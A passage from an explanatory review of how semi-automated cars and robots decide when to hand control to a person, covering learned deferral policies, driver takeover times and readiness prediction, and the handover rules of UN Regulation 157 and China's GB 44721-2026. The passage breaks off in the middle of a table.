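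The disadvantage of learning from outcomes alone is that serious outcomes are rare, whereas a model of the driver's actions can learn something from every press of the brake. If a person crashes at a certain type of junction once in 1,000 passes and the machine crashes twice in 1,000, each would have to drive through about 23,000 times before a standard statistical test could reliably detect the difference. Close approaches are more common, so a manager can learn from them sooner, but they may be a poor guide to crashes.

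When the driver changes, a manager that has learned only from the previous driver's outcomes also has to wait for the new driver's outcomes, while the two-layer method can reuse its road data.

The manager also can't tell a distracted driver from an attentive one if the scene outside looks the same. Fuchs and colleagues partly avoid this by assuming the manager can estimate what each driver sees, using clues such as darkness, weather and blocked views. That estimate is a simple model of the human, so even this system doesn't rely entirely on outcomes.

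### Learning from what the person allows

A car can also learn from the person's reactions to its plans. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes a system with four levels of autonomy.

| Level | Who acts | Feedback the system can receive |
|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | The person | None |
| Verified | The machine, once the person approves | Approval or disapproval |
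| Supervised | The machine, while the person watches | An override, or nothing |
| Unsupervised | The machine | None |

The system estimates how likely each kind of feedback is in each situation, then picks the level of autonomy with the lowest expected penalty, including the person's effort. Suppose the penalty is 1 for asking for approval, 0.3 for supervision and 4 for an override. If the person overrides a manoeuvre 10 per cent of the time, supervised autonomy has an average penalty of 0.7, which is better than asking. At 30 per cent, the average rises to 1.5, so the system should ask first.

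The system has to try a new level to learn about it, but it must get the person's permission first. Basich and colleagues call this gated exploration. It is safer than the optimistic exploration of UCRL2-MC, which tries unfamiliar drivers without permission.

In the driving experiment, a simulated car on a single-lane road comes up behind a parked car or a slow tractor and has to pass it in the oncoming lane. It may not see oncoming traffic until it edges out, and a car behind may then fill the space it left. At first, the car has to ask before pulling out. Once it is in the oncoming lane, it can't safely stop and wait for an answer, so it has to rely on the person to override it. With fewer than 60 pieces of feedback, the system had learned the best level for almost 90 per cent of states, and it had rarely or never visited the rest. It eventually passed the obstacle without any supervision.

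The "best" level is the one with the lowest penalty, given what the person allows. Basich and colleagues acknowledge that the system is only as competent as the person believes it is. A driver who trusts the car too much will approve dangerous overtaking, and the system will learn that it no longer needs to ask. The proof that it learns the best level also assumes that the person's feedback is consistent and eventually stabilizes. The experiment used no real drivers and left out the transfer of control.

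Correct feedback can also look random to the system. One of the paper's examples is a robot that can open doors by pushing but not by pulling, and can't tell the two kinds apart. A person who approves only the push doors seems to the robot to be answering at random. A follow-up paper, *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and Zilberstein, 2020), uses the feedback to find important features missing from the system's description of the situation. In a car, approvals that seemed inconsistent might reveal that drivers were responding to something the system had ignored, such as a bend that hides oncoming traffic.

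### Why the Delft network lost to a decision tree

A system that learns from outcomes can learn only what the reward measures, and only if training produces enough of the outcomes that matter. The Delft student project *Optimizing driving entity switching of semi-automated vehicles under automation degradation* had trouble with both. At each step, its network could leave the current driver in control, suggest a switch, enforce one or make an emergency stop. The simulated person accepted 80 per cent of suggestions, rejected 10 per cent and ignored the rest. The table compares two versions of the deep Q-network with the hand-written decision tree over 5,000 simulated drives each.

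| Policy | Drives ending in an accident (%) | Drives completed (%) | Enforced handovers to the person that had approval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 1.3 | 17.6 | 100 |
| Extended network | 2.6 | 0.1 | 58 |
| Basic network | 17.9 | 6.4 | 22 |

The extended network had twice as many accidents as the tree even though it almost never finished a drive. Assuming every drive ended in completion, an accident or an emergency stop, the network stopped the car in about 97 per cent of drives, and only 57 per cent of those stops were correct by the project's definition. The tree stopped the car in about 81 per cent of drives, and all of its stops were correct.

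The original reward penalised accidents and high risk, and rewarded low risk and reaching the end of the drive. With this reward, the network did not learn to get the driver's approval before switching, and it made many needless suggestions. The project then added rewards for particular actions under particular conditions. Some of those conditions rarely occurred in training, so the network had few chances to discover the rewards. More than 200 training experiments with different rewards didn't solve the problem.

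However, the tree also collected more reward than the networks, so the reward did favour the safer policy and the networks failed to find it. The project concludes that the learning algorithm or the training setup may have been at fault, rather than the reward. It also suggests that the tree would do badly with noisy sensor readings and that a well-trained network might cope better, but didn't test this.

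A related Delft project had more success with a narrower task, in which the driver asks to change the level of automation and the system decides how to respond. Latoškinas's *Reinforcement Learning approach for decision-making in driver control shifting for semi-autonomous driving* compares a deep Q-network with a decision tree over a million simulated requests. The network took an average of 4.5 seconds to satisfy a request, compared with 5 seconds for the tree, but its slowest response took 63 seconds, compared with 40 for the tree. Neither made an unsafe switch, because the simulation allowed switches only to levels that were safe at that moment.

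This reward depended mainly on whether the driver's request was satisfied, with small penalties for waiting and for needless warnings. But when Latoškinas removed the penalty for doing nothing, the network missed an available switch in about 1 per cent of its actions, compared with fewer than 1 in 100,000 before. For a real car, the ban on unsafe switches seems more useful, since it doesn't depend on what the network has learned. However, the ban requires information about which levels are safe, which the simulation supplied without error.

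### A robot that learned when to ask

None of the systems above made its decisions with real people. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) tested a learned policy on 20 people who supervised a four-legged Boston Dynamics Spot robot as it explored an outdoor area. When the robot got stuck, the supervisors could help by marking a point on a map for it to walk to.

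The researchers trained the policy on logs of 134 missions in a simulator, supplemented with interventions from a model of earlier users. At each moment, the policy either lets the robot continue or asks for help. It earns 1 point when the robot explores new ground and loses 1 when it doesn't. If a person responds to a request and the explored area then grows by $\Delta$ square metres, the reward is

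$$1+\frac{10}{1+e^{-\Delta}}$$

which is at least 6 for any progress at all. That might seem to encourage constant requests. But a request loses a point if help arrives and achieves nothing, or if nobody responds and the robot gets moving by itself.

Each participant did three ten-minute sessions in random order: one without alerts, one with alerts from fixed rules and one with the learned policy. The fixed rules triggered an alert when, for example, the robot had moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds. Participants also had to check objects the robot had detected, so they couldn't watch the robot all the time.

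| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed rules | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress (%) | – | 47 | 63 |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Recovery time after an alert (seconds) | – | 14.0 | 11.0 |

The robot explored 14 per cent more ground with the learned policy than with the fixed rules, and participants reported a lower workload. Both differences were statistically significant. Recovery time, participants' trust in the robot and their ratings of how useful the alerts were did not differ significantly. Most participants were novices, so the results may not apply to experienced operators.

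The policy does include a simple human model. During training, the network also predicted how much progress the robot would make alone and how much it would make after a person stepped in. In simulation, adding these two predictions increased the explored area from 220 to 232 square metres with expert help and from 199 to 217 with novice help. With novices, most of that gain came from predicting the robot's own progress, but predicting the value of human help had more effect on how far the robot got in the ten seconds after an alert. A system that learns from outcomes can therefore still benefit from estimating how much the person will help, without predicting each of their actions.

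The simulator also let Jiang and colleagues check whether the help had caused the progress. They replayed 40 situations with and without an intervention, a comparison that logs from real cars can't provide. The robot explored 7.7 square metres more with the intervention.

A robot like this has a much easier job than a car. It can stand still while it waits, a bad request usually wastes only time, and the person never has to steer. Remote assistance for robotaxis is more like the robot's situation, at least when the vehicle has already stopped. A moving car has to keep driving until somebody takes over. Even with the learned policy, the robot needed 11 seconds on average to start moving again after an alert, and a car at 70 miles per hour travels nearly 350 metres in that time.

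## Handing over in time: warning and driver readiness

The decision to hand over control should depend on how likely the driver is to make a mistake just after taking over. That chance may be far higher for somebody who has been reading for half an hour than for an attentive driver.

In *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) put 41 people in a simulator built from a real car's cockpit. The simulated car drove itself along a motorway at 100 km/h until it approached roadworks that blocked its lane. The driver then had between 4 and 10 seconds' warning to slow down and move into a lane of traffic on the right. About 350 of the 1,312 takeovers ended in a collision. The scenario was hard, and nobody drove the whole route by hand for comparison, so we can't tell how many of the collisions the handover caused. But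 a deferral rule that assumed an attentive driver would probably have predicted far fewer collisions.

### Comparing the machine with the driver a few seconds later

Suppose the car sends a takeover request now, $w$ seconds before the driver has to be in control. The machine drives during those $w$ seconds whether or not it sends the request, so any mistakes it makes in that time don't affect the choice. The two options differ only on the stretch of road that follows. Let $L_M(x_t)$ be the machine's expected loss on that stretch, and $L_H(x_t,w)$ the driver's expected loss there after $w$ seconds' warning. The car has to predict both from what it knows now, $x_t$. If $c$ is the penalty for interrupting the driver, the car should send the request when

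$$L_H(x_t,w)+c\;<\;L_M(x_t)$$

The rule therefore compares the machine that is driving now with the person who would be driving $w$ seconds from now.

At the wet roadworks in the earlier example, the machine errs in 8 per cent of cases and an attentive driver in 3 per cent. Suppose a driver who has been watching a film errs in 4 per cent of cases after 12 seconds' warning and in 20 per cent after 4 seconds. Suppose also that we add 1 percentage point to the driver's error rate to account for the interruption. The car should hand over if 12 seconds are left, because the driver's total of 5 is less than the machine's 8, but keep control and slow down if only 4 seconds are left, because the driver's total is then 21. A rule that used the attentive driver's 3 per cent would hand over in both cases.

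All this assumes that the machine can drive safely for another $w$ seconds. If a sensor failure prevents that, the driver can't take over in time either, and the car must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre.

### How far the car travels during the warning

At 130 km/h, a car covers 36.1 metres every second, or about 361 metres in 10 seconds. The table gives the distance for other speeds and warning times.

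| Speed | 4 seconds | 7 seconds | 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 67 m | 117 m | 167 m |
| 100 km/h | 111 m | 194 m | 278 m |
| 130 km/h | 144 m | 253 m | 361 m |

The car needs notice of the problem from at least this far away. An up-to-date map can provide that much notice of planned roadworks, but not of a load that has just fallen off a lorry.

Slowing down gives the driver more time to take over. If the car brakes gently from 130 to 80 km/h over the 10 seconds, it covers about 292 metres instead of 361. At 80 km/h, the remaining 69 metres take another 3 seconds.

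### How long drivers take

In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles on takeovers. They measure takeover time up to the driver's first deliberate input, which researchers usually define as turning the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10 per cent of the way down. In a meta-analysis they cite, the average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but individual studies' averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In reports from four manufacturers, 1,143 takeovers in real cars averaged only 1.14 seconds. Liang and colleagues take this as a sign that simulator times can differ substantially from real ones. The drivers in the real cars may also have been watching the road more closely.

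The review lists 23 factors that affect takeover time. Some concern the road and the car, such as traffic, weather and the form of the warning. Others concern the driver, such as age, trust in the automation and drowsiness, which can build up on a long automated drive. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues, young drivers took over in an average of 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. A phone conversation in light traffic raised the average only to 2.76 seconds. The evidence on age is mixed, since older drivers were slower in one experiment in the review and no slower in another.

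Takeover times are also skewed, with a long tail of slow responses. In one of the experiments, young drivers who had been reading took an average of 3.61 seconds to take over in a non-urgent situation, with a standard deviation of 1.79 seconds. If their times followed a log-normal curve, a common skewed shape, one driver in 20 would need more than 7 seconds, which is the warning time in many experiments, and one in 100 would need more than 9.6 seconds.

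A driver who has just touched the controls still has to avoid the hazard. Liang and colleagues therefore propose that the warning should be

$$\text{warning}=\text{predicted takeover time}+\text{buffer}$$

where the buffer is the time left for the manoeuvre. One group of researchers tried buffers of 3 to 6 seconds and found that 4 seconds was the shortest that kept collisions below their chosen limit. The next table adds 4 seconds to the times of the drivers who had been reading.

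| Share of drivers covered | Takeover time | Warning needed | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.2 s | 7.2 s | 260 m |
| 95% | 7.0 s | 11.0 s | 397 m |
| 99% | 9.6 s | 13.6 s | 491 m |

Allowing for the slowest drivers nearly doubles the warning distance. These figures may still be too low, because Liang and colleagues expect slower drivers to need a longer buffer as well. If cars could detect which drivers were slow on a given day, they would not have to warn everyone 491 metres ahead.

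Liang and colleagues also estimated the buffer by averaging the warning times recommended in earlier experiments, and got 6 seconds. But in eight of the 11 studies they tabulate, the recommended warning was at least as long as the longest one tested, so the average partly reflects which warning times the researchers tested.

Drivers also take over more slowly when they have more warning. In one of the tabulated experiments, doubling the warning from 5 to 10 seconds raised the average takeover time from 2.05 to 2.60 seconds, though the buffer still grew from about 3 to 7.4 seconds. A system that predicts takeover time therefore has to account for the length of the warning it will give.

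### A fast response can still be a poor one

One driver in Sun and colleagues' experiment had 8 seconds' warning and braked after about 1 second, an excellent result by any measure of takeover time. The car was then 190 metres from the roadworks. The driver slowed down, started to change lanes, accelerated too hesitantly and collided with a car approaching from behind, 9.4 seconds after taking over.

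According to Liang and colleagues, drivers given little warning tend to respond sooner but perform worse, and some overreact. The time people take to get their hands back on the wheel hardly changes across situations, perhaps because the movement is partly a reflex, so it is a poor measure of whether they have understood what is happening on the road.

The best evidence from real roads comes from *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026), which covers 6,206 takeovers in cars with Level 2 systems, drawn from recordings of 364 drivers. It excludes takeovers made to turn, change lanes or stop at a red light. Most of these drivers received no takeover request, so the study measures time from when the system switched off. In 65.6 per cent of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver had started to act before the system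 switched off, usually by a fraction of a second.

Wang and Zhou measured danger by the time to collision, which is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 2,031 of the takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5 per cent of these, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before it. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. They estimated that about a quarter of the closing cases were still unresolved after five seconds.

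The arithmetic of braking explains part of this delay. Let $d$ be the gap, $v$ the closing speed and $b$ the amount by which the car is braking harder than the vehicle ahead. The time to collision then changes at a rate of

$$-1+\frac{b\,d}{v^2}$$

seconds per second. With a gap of 40 metres and a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the time to collision is 4 seconds. If the driver brakes 1 m/s² harder than the vehicle ahead, it keeps falling, by 0.6 seconds every second. It starts to rise only when the difference exceeds 2.5 m/s². A driver who responds at once with a light touch of the brake can therefore be in more danger a second later.

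These results don't show that taking over made things worse. The drivers often stepped in because a gap was already closing, and nobody knows what the system would have done next. These drivers were also supposed to be watching the road, so a Level 3 driver looking up from a book would probably need longer to get the situation under control.

### Predicting whether the driver is ready

If a car could predict how a particular driver would respond, it could adjust the warning or not hand over control. *DeepTake* (Pakdamanian, Sheng and colleagues, 2021) trained neural networks to predict this using data from the 10 seconds before a takeover request. The networks used the driver's eye movements, heart rate and skin conductance, which rises with stress. They also used the driver's answers to a questionnaire about stress and workload, what the driver was doing, and the car's speed, lane position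 and distance to the hazard.

DeepTake makes three predictions, each of which sorts the driver into a class.

| Prediction | Classes | DeepTake's accuracy (%) | Best other method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the driver respond? | Yes, no | 96 | 92 |
| How soon? | Under 2.6 s, 2.6 to 6.1 s, over 6.1 s | 93 | 73 |
| How well? | Low, medium, high | 83 | 82 |

The third prediction is of quality, which the researchers judged by how far the car moved sideways to avoid an obstacle. Moving over by about one lane counted as high quality, swerving further as medium and staying in the lane as low. DeepTake was much better than the alternatives only at predicting the time. When the researchers split the time into five classes instead of three, DeepTake's accuracy fell to 77 per cent.

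For a deferral rule, quality is the most important of the three, and DeepTake got it wrong about one time in six. The time classes are also too coarse for setting a warning. "Over 6.1 seconds" could mean 7 seconds or 20, a difference of nearly 470 metres at 130 km/h. Pakdamanian and colleagues say future versions should predict the time as a number, which would take more data.

The accuracy may not be as high on the road, for several reasons. The data came from 17 people aged 18 to 30, who sat at a 30-inch monitor with a game-style steering wheel. Apart from a car to follow, the simulated road had no traffic to avoid, so a driver could swerve without looking. Drivers took over by pressing two buttons on the wheel, which a person can do without understanding the scene. The alarm sounded about 140 metres before the hazard, which gave drivers about 13 seconds at the test's lower speeds but would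 give them less than 4 at 130 km/h. Pakdamanian and colleagues acknowledge that the simple set-up may have affected people's behaviour, and that the networks may have relied on a few features that recurred in the test.

A less accurate predictor could still be useful for deciding when to warn the driver. Pakdamanian and colleagues suggest that when the predicted takeover time is too long, the car could warn the driver to focus less on the phone or book. A mistaken prediction would then only slightly annoy the driver, whereas a mistaken handover could cause a crash.

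### Predicting the first seconds of driving

Sun and colleagues used their collisions to test a model that starts operating after the handover. They trained a simulated driver by trial and error on a busy motorway, then gave it three human limits: it misjudges the distance to other vehicles, especially far ones; it is averse to fast-approaching objects; and its actions take effect after a delay of up to 2 seconds.

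The strength of each limit varies between people and from moment to moment, so the model infers it from the driver's behaviour. It keeps 20 candidate settings. For each one, it simulates the last half-second of driving and compares the result with what the car did, giving more weight to the settings that match best. It then uses the weighted average to simulate the next 3 seconds and gives a warning if the simulated driver crashes.

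The researchers ran it on 200 of the takeovers that ended in a collision. They compared it with a simulated driver without human limits and with a calculation that assumed every vehicle would hold its speed and direction. The table gives the share of collisions each method predicted in time.

| Method | At least 0.5 s before (%) | At least 1 s before (%) | At least 2 s before (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
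| Adapts to the driver's limits | 89.5 | 80.5 | 58.5 |
| No human limits | 41.5 | 12.0 | 0.0 |
| Constant speed and direction | 22.0 | 19.5 | 15.0 |

Because every one of these takeovers ended in a collision, the test can't measure how often the model would raise a false alarm. A system that always predicted a crash would have scored 100 per cent. Suppose one real takeover in 1,000 led to a collision and the model flagged 5 per cent of the safe ones. In 100,000 takeovers, it would catch about 90 of the 100 collisions and give about 5,000 false warnings, more than 50 for each correct one.

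The model could help the car decide whether to give up control completely, but not whether to send a takeover request, because it first needs data from the person's driving. Sun and colleagues suggest that when a driver's actions are lagging, the automation could keep control briefly or prepare the brakes. That would reduce the driver's expected loss after a handover, so it would be safe to hand over in more situations.

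### The hazard matters as well as the driver

A predictor that focuses on the driver's body may be measuring the wrong thing. In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) tested 38 people in a simulator with two hazards, a pedestrian walking into the road and a crashed vehicle blocking a lane. Before the takeover request, participants had no other task, held a conversation or did a spoken memory test.

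After their first input, drivers took about 15 seconds to get clear of the pedestrian and 8.6 seconds to get clear of the crashed vehicle. With the pedestrian, conversation and the memory test changed the average time by about half a second or less, too little to distinguish from chance. Drivers also braked harder and less steadily for the pedestrian. The tasks affected some measures of speed and braking, but only in combination with the type of hazard. Drivers' overall skin conductance level, a typical input for a readiness model, didn't differ reliably between tasks or hazards.

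This doesn't mean that distraction is harmless. Timing started at the first input, so it left out any delay in noticing the hazard, when a distracted driver would be expected to lose the most time. Both tasks also left people free to watch the road. In the DeepTake study, where some people were reading from a tablet, what the driver had been doing clearly affected takeover time and quality, and reading had a larger effect than conversation. A longer manoeuvre also isn't necessarily worse, since a driver may be waiting for a pedestrian to move.

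The result suggests that a single readiness score for the driver isn't enough. The same person might be ready to steer around a broken-down car but not to deal with a child in the road. This is why the driver's expected loss in the rule, $L_H(x_t,w)$, depends on the road ahead.

### Deferring before the machine fails

So far the length of the warning, $w$, has been fixed. A real car can also delay the request, which gives it more information but leaves the driver less time. Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Pre-emptive learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, studied this choice for medical treatment. A treatment policy may look harmless today but lead to harm next week, when a doctor can do less about it.

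Their method, SLTD, first learns from past records how patients respond to treatment, allowing the response to change over time. The records don't settle this completely, so it draws many models that are all consistent with them. In each model, it calculates the value of continuing with the machine's policy, $V_M$, and the value of deferring to the doctor now, $V_H$. The value of continuing includes the chance to defer later, so the comparison shows what a delay would cost. SLTD defers at time $t$ in state $s$ when

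$$P\big(V_{M,t}(s)<V_{H,t}(s)-c\big)>\tau$$

where the probability is the share of models in which deferring now is better by more than its penalty $c$, and $\tau$ is a threshold set by the designer.

Joshi and colleagues tested SLTD on three simulations. In the first, an artificial problem with eight states, the machine makes bad choices whose penalties come a few steps later. The other two simulate treatment for sepsis and diabetes. Higher scores are better.

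| Method | Artificial problem | Sepsis | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLTD | 5.85 | −0.34 | 65.2 |
| SLTD, looking only one step ahead | 4.87 | −0.39 | 64.9 |
| SLTD, assuming responses never change | 5.94 | −1.46 | 50.4 |
| Machine never defers | 4.88 | −0.83 | 25.8 |

Looking further ahead made a large difference only in the artificial problem, which the researchers designed to require it. In the medical simulations, the machine's bad choices caused some of their harm immediately, so looking one step ahead was almost as good. Roadworks seem closer to the artificial problem, because nothing goes wrong on the approach. No doctors took part in the tests, and the penalty for deferring doesn't depend on how suddenly the doctor has to step in.

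The same reasoning could decide when to send a takeover request. Suppose a car is 12 seconds from roadworks marked on its map, and there is a 25 per cent chance that the layout is confusing. The machine errs 1 per cent of the time in a clear layout and 30 per cent in a confusing one, which averages to about the 8 per cent used earlier. The driver's figures are the same as before.

1. If the car sends the request now, the driver has 12 seconds and errs 4 per cent of the time. With 1 point for the interruption, the expected loss is 5.
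2. If the car waits until it is 4 seconds away, its cameras can see the layout. When the layout is clear, the machine keeps control, for a loss of 1.
3. When the layout is confusing, the car has two bad options. The machine's loss would be 30 and the driver's, after only 4 seconds' warning, would be 20 plus 1 for the interruption. It should hand over, for a loss of 21.
4. The expected loss of waiting is therefore $0.75\times1+0.25\times21=6$. This is more than 5, so the car should send the request now.

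A rule based only on current conditions would wait, because the road is still clear and well marked. Waiting becomes the better choice if the chance of a confusing layout is below 20 per cent.

SLTD's threshold could cause problems in a car because it applies to the share of models in which deferring gives a lower loss, regardless of how much lower. Suppose that waiting adds 50 points to the loss in 10 models out of 100 and reduces it by 1 point in the other 90. On average, waiting adds 4.1 points, but with $\tau$ at 0.5 the car would wait. A designer could set $\tau$ very low or, as in the steps above, compare the average losses instead.

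### Early warnings and false alarms

In the roadworks example, the car is right to send the request early, but three times out of four the driver will find a clear layout that the machine could have handled. After a few of these, the driver might ignore the next request. Liang and colleagues cite a warning by Huang and Pitts that drivers may treat early requests as false alarms, which is dangerous if they then don't respond.

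Suppose a history of needless requests makes this driver slower to put the film away, so that their error after 12 seconds' warning rises from 4 to 6 per cent. The expected loss from an early request is then 7, so waiting, with an expected loss of 6, becomes the better choice. This comparison assumes that the driver would respond to the later request as well as before. Each needless request therefore adds to the risk in later drives, which the rule leaves out if it considers one drive at a time. Similarly, each deferral to a tired person affects the next.

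It is less clear when a warning comes too early. Liang and colleagues hypothesize that outcomes improve as the warning gets longer, reach a peak and then slowly get worse, partly because drivers find a very early request inefficient or unconvincing. They leave this curve for others to measure. The studies they cite differ on where the peak is. One tested warnings from 3 to 60 seconds and recommended 10, while older people in another preferred 45 seconds to 15. Speed matters too, since a third study found 7 seconds too long at 80 km/h but suitable at 100 to 130 km/h. A fixed warning time is therefore hard to justify, apart from any legal minimum.

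The DeepTake experiment shows how difficult it is to study false alarms. Half of the alarms its participants heard were false, and some hazards came with no alarm. The researchers did this to keep participants from trusting the system too much, and told them to stay attentive. Drivers who had heard one false alarm in a year might respond quite differently.

A car could avoid part of the trade-off by splitting the warning in two. At 12 seconds, it could prompt the driver to look up while the machine keeps driving. At 4 seconds, it would send a takeover request only if the layout was confusing. Suppose the first message adds 0.3 points to the loss and cuts the driver's later error from 20 to 8 per cent, since they have already seen the cones. The expected loss is then $0.3+0.75\times1+0.25\times(8+1)=3.3$, lower than for either an early request or a late one. The benefit depends on the driver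 taking in the scene, and a glance up doesn't guarantee that, as Feng's example showed.

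## How vehicles on the road hand over control today

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets international rules for Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane for long periods without input from the driver. It lists a set of conditions, and the car must send a takeover request as soon as any one of them fails. The rules do not require the car to compare the machine's expected loss with the driver's.

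The regulation came into force in January 2021, and the United Nations lists 57 parties to it. It originally limited these systems to 60 km/h, but the 2023 version allows up to 130 km/h. The systems may operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic, which in practice means motorways and similar roads.

### What triggers a takeover request

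| Trigger | When the request must start |
|---|---|
| Planned event, such as the motorway exit | Early enough for the car to stop before the event if nobody responds |
| Unplanned event, such as roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings or a fallen load | On detection |
| Failure that stops the system meeting the regulation | On detection |
| Driver out of the seat | After one second |
| Driver's seat belt unbuckled | At once |
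| Driver apparently unavailable | After a warning of at most 15 seconds |
| Driver presses a pedal hard enough | At once |

The first two rows describe ways to enforce the operational design domain. Manufacturers must declare in advance which types of situation will trigger a takeover request, and the same list applies to every owner. A driver who is nervous in rain and a professional who drives in it daily both get the request at the same point in a downpour, whereas a learned deferral rule could treat them differently.

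Fault detection also differs from estimating error. The system must check itself continuously, for example by confirming that its sensors have picked up an object at their declared range since the car started. This check can reveal a dirty or broken sensor, but not that a machine with working sensors is about to misread a row of cones, which is the kind of error a learned rule tries to predict.

The regulation requires the machine to be compared with a person before the car goes on sale. In situations without a more specific test, the system must perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". If a machine met that standard everywhere in its domain, there would be little reason for a learned rule to hand over control there, unless the driver was unusually good or knew something the sensors had not detected. Outside the domain, the machine may not drive. The regulation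 therefore leaves a learned rule less to decide than the theory suggests, though a machine that meets the standard overall may still be worse than its driver at particular junctions or in particular weather.

### What happens after the request

The machine keeps driving after it asks the driver to take over. It may slow down, but it must not stop unless the situation requires it. The car must switch off any film playing on its own screen. The warning must become more insistent within 4 seconds. If the driver still hasn't responded, the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre no earlier than 10 seconds after the request started, though it may begin the manoeuvre immediately if there is a severe failure.

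For a planned event, these rules set a minimum distance, which must cover 10 seconds of driving and then a stop, normally with a deceleration of no more than 4 m/s². The table assumes that the car holds its speed for the full 10 seconds and then brakes at that limit.

| Speed | Distance in 10 seconds | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m |
| 100 km/h | 278 m | 96 m | 374 m |
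| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m |

A car can reach a hazard before the 10 seconds are up. If a load falls off a lorry 100 metres ahead, a car at 130 km/h will reach it in under 3 seconds. The machine issues the request when it detects the hazard, but it has to brake or swerve itself. During such an emergency manoeuvre, the regulation allows it to delay handing over until the danger of a collision has passed, whoever is in the driver's seat.

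In normal operation, a driver can take over by steering, or by braking or accelerating with a hand on the wheel. After the system asks the driver to take over, holding the wheel is also enough if the system confirms that the driver is attentive. It needs only one sign of attention, such as looking mainly at the road ahead or in the mirrors. A driver who has just looked up from a film, as in Feng's example, could pass this check without having understood the scene.

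If the driver brakes without holding the wheel, the car slows down and sends a request to take over, but keeps steering. A tap on the brake therefore no longer hands over full control, as it did for the Level 2 driver who switched off the system by accident. Once the driver has taken over, the car may help with steering for a while, then gradually stop. Automatic emergency braking must stay on.

### An unavailable driver

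The car must keep checking that the driver is able to take over. It needs at least two signs of availability from the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of a control that only the driver can reach. Without them it must warn the driver immediately, and if the driver does not respond within 15 seconds, it must send a takeover request.

Suppose a driver on a dry, empty motorway falls asleep just after passing the checks. Detection could take 30 seconds and the warning another 15, and the car would then wait at least 10 more before starting to stop. At 130 km/h, it would cover about 2 kilometres in those 55 seconds.

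A learned rule that considered only the next stretch of road would do the opposite and keep the machine driving, because only the driver's chance of error has gone up. The regulation treats a sleeping driver as a reason to request a takeover because a Level 3 car may need that driver at any moment, such as when a sensor fails or rain starts. A rule that considered risk over the whole drive could reach a similar conclusion, since driving on without a backup is dangerous if the machine will soon need one. It would also account for how soon that might be, so with 50 kilometres of clear motorway ahead, the car might try for several minutes to wake the driver before stopping.

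These checks classify drivers as available or unavailable. They do not estimate how likely a driver is to make a mistake at the roadworks ahead, so they are not a human model in the sense used in learning to defer, even if a manufacturer trains a neural network to recognise closed eyes. The regulation lets the system judge the driver unavailable "at any time", so a manufacturer could add a learned estimate that was stricter than the required checks, but could not use it to skip them.

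### China's standard for Level 3 and Level 4

China's first mandatory national standard for these systems, GB 44721-2026, has much in common with the UN regulation. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide compiled with the help of language models, the authorities issued it on 30 July 2026 and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The news outlet TechNode reports that the final text is now public and also covers remote assistance. Under the June draft, models already approved would get an extra year to comply, according to 贝壳财经's *自动驾驶新国标公示，要求系统应达到“合格驾驶人”水平* (2026).

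Sun Hang, who helped draft the standard, explained its driver checks in an interview with the state news agency Xinhua, *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线 从这些方面读懂新国标* (唐, 2026). A Level 3 car must monitor whether the driver is in the seat and wearing a seat belt. It must also judge whether the driver is able to take over, using at least two indicators, such as closed eyes or a lowered head, and each judgement must take no more than 30 seconds. As in the UN rules, the machine must be at least as safe as a qualified and attentive driver.

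Reports that the standard requires a 10-second warning come from two academics. Xiong Lu, a dean at Tongji University, told the state broadcaster in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨L3、L4级自动驾驶，离我们还有多远？* (2026) that a Level 3 system must give the driver 10 seconds to take over in a dangerous situation it cannot handle. Ji Xuehong of North China University of Technology said in 经济参考报's *适用于L3级和L4级 自动驾驶系统安全要求国标发布* (2026) that the driver becomes responsible if they have not taken over within 10 seconds of the request. Xinhua's interview with Sun Hang does not include the 10-second figure, so both claims still need checking against the official text. The Chinese requirement may resemble the UN one, under which the car must wait at least 10 seconds before it starts to stop.

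The claim about blame is the more doubtful one. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* describes September 2026 guidance from China's Supreme People's Court, under which courts use the Civil Code and the Road Traffic Safety Law to decide compensation for crashes. A driver who missed a 10-second deadline might still be at fault under those laws, but a court would also have to consider whether a defect in the car caused the crash.

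### Stopping as a third option

The minimal risk manoeuvre turns the choice between two drivers into a choice among three actions. Let $q$ be the chance that the driver responds to a request in time, $L_H$ the driver's expected loss after responding, $L_S$ the loss from stopping and $c$ the penalty for the interruption. Since the car will stop if nobody responds, the expected loss of sending a request is

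$$q\,L_H+(1-q)\,L_S+c$$

The car could also let the machine carry on, with loss $L_M$, or stop straight away, with loss $L_S$.

At the wet roadworks, $L_M$ was 8 percentage points, $L_H$ was 4 after a long warning and $c$ was 1. Suppose the loss from stopping is 6 on a hard shoulder, including the trouble of interrupting the journey, and 15 in a lane with traffic behind. An awake driver responds 95 per cent of the time and a sleeping one 20 per cent.

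| Driver | Where the car can stop | Send a request | Carry on | Stop at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
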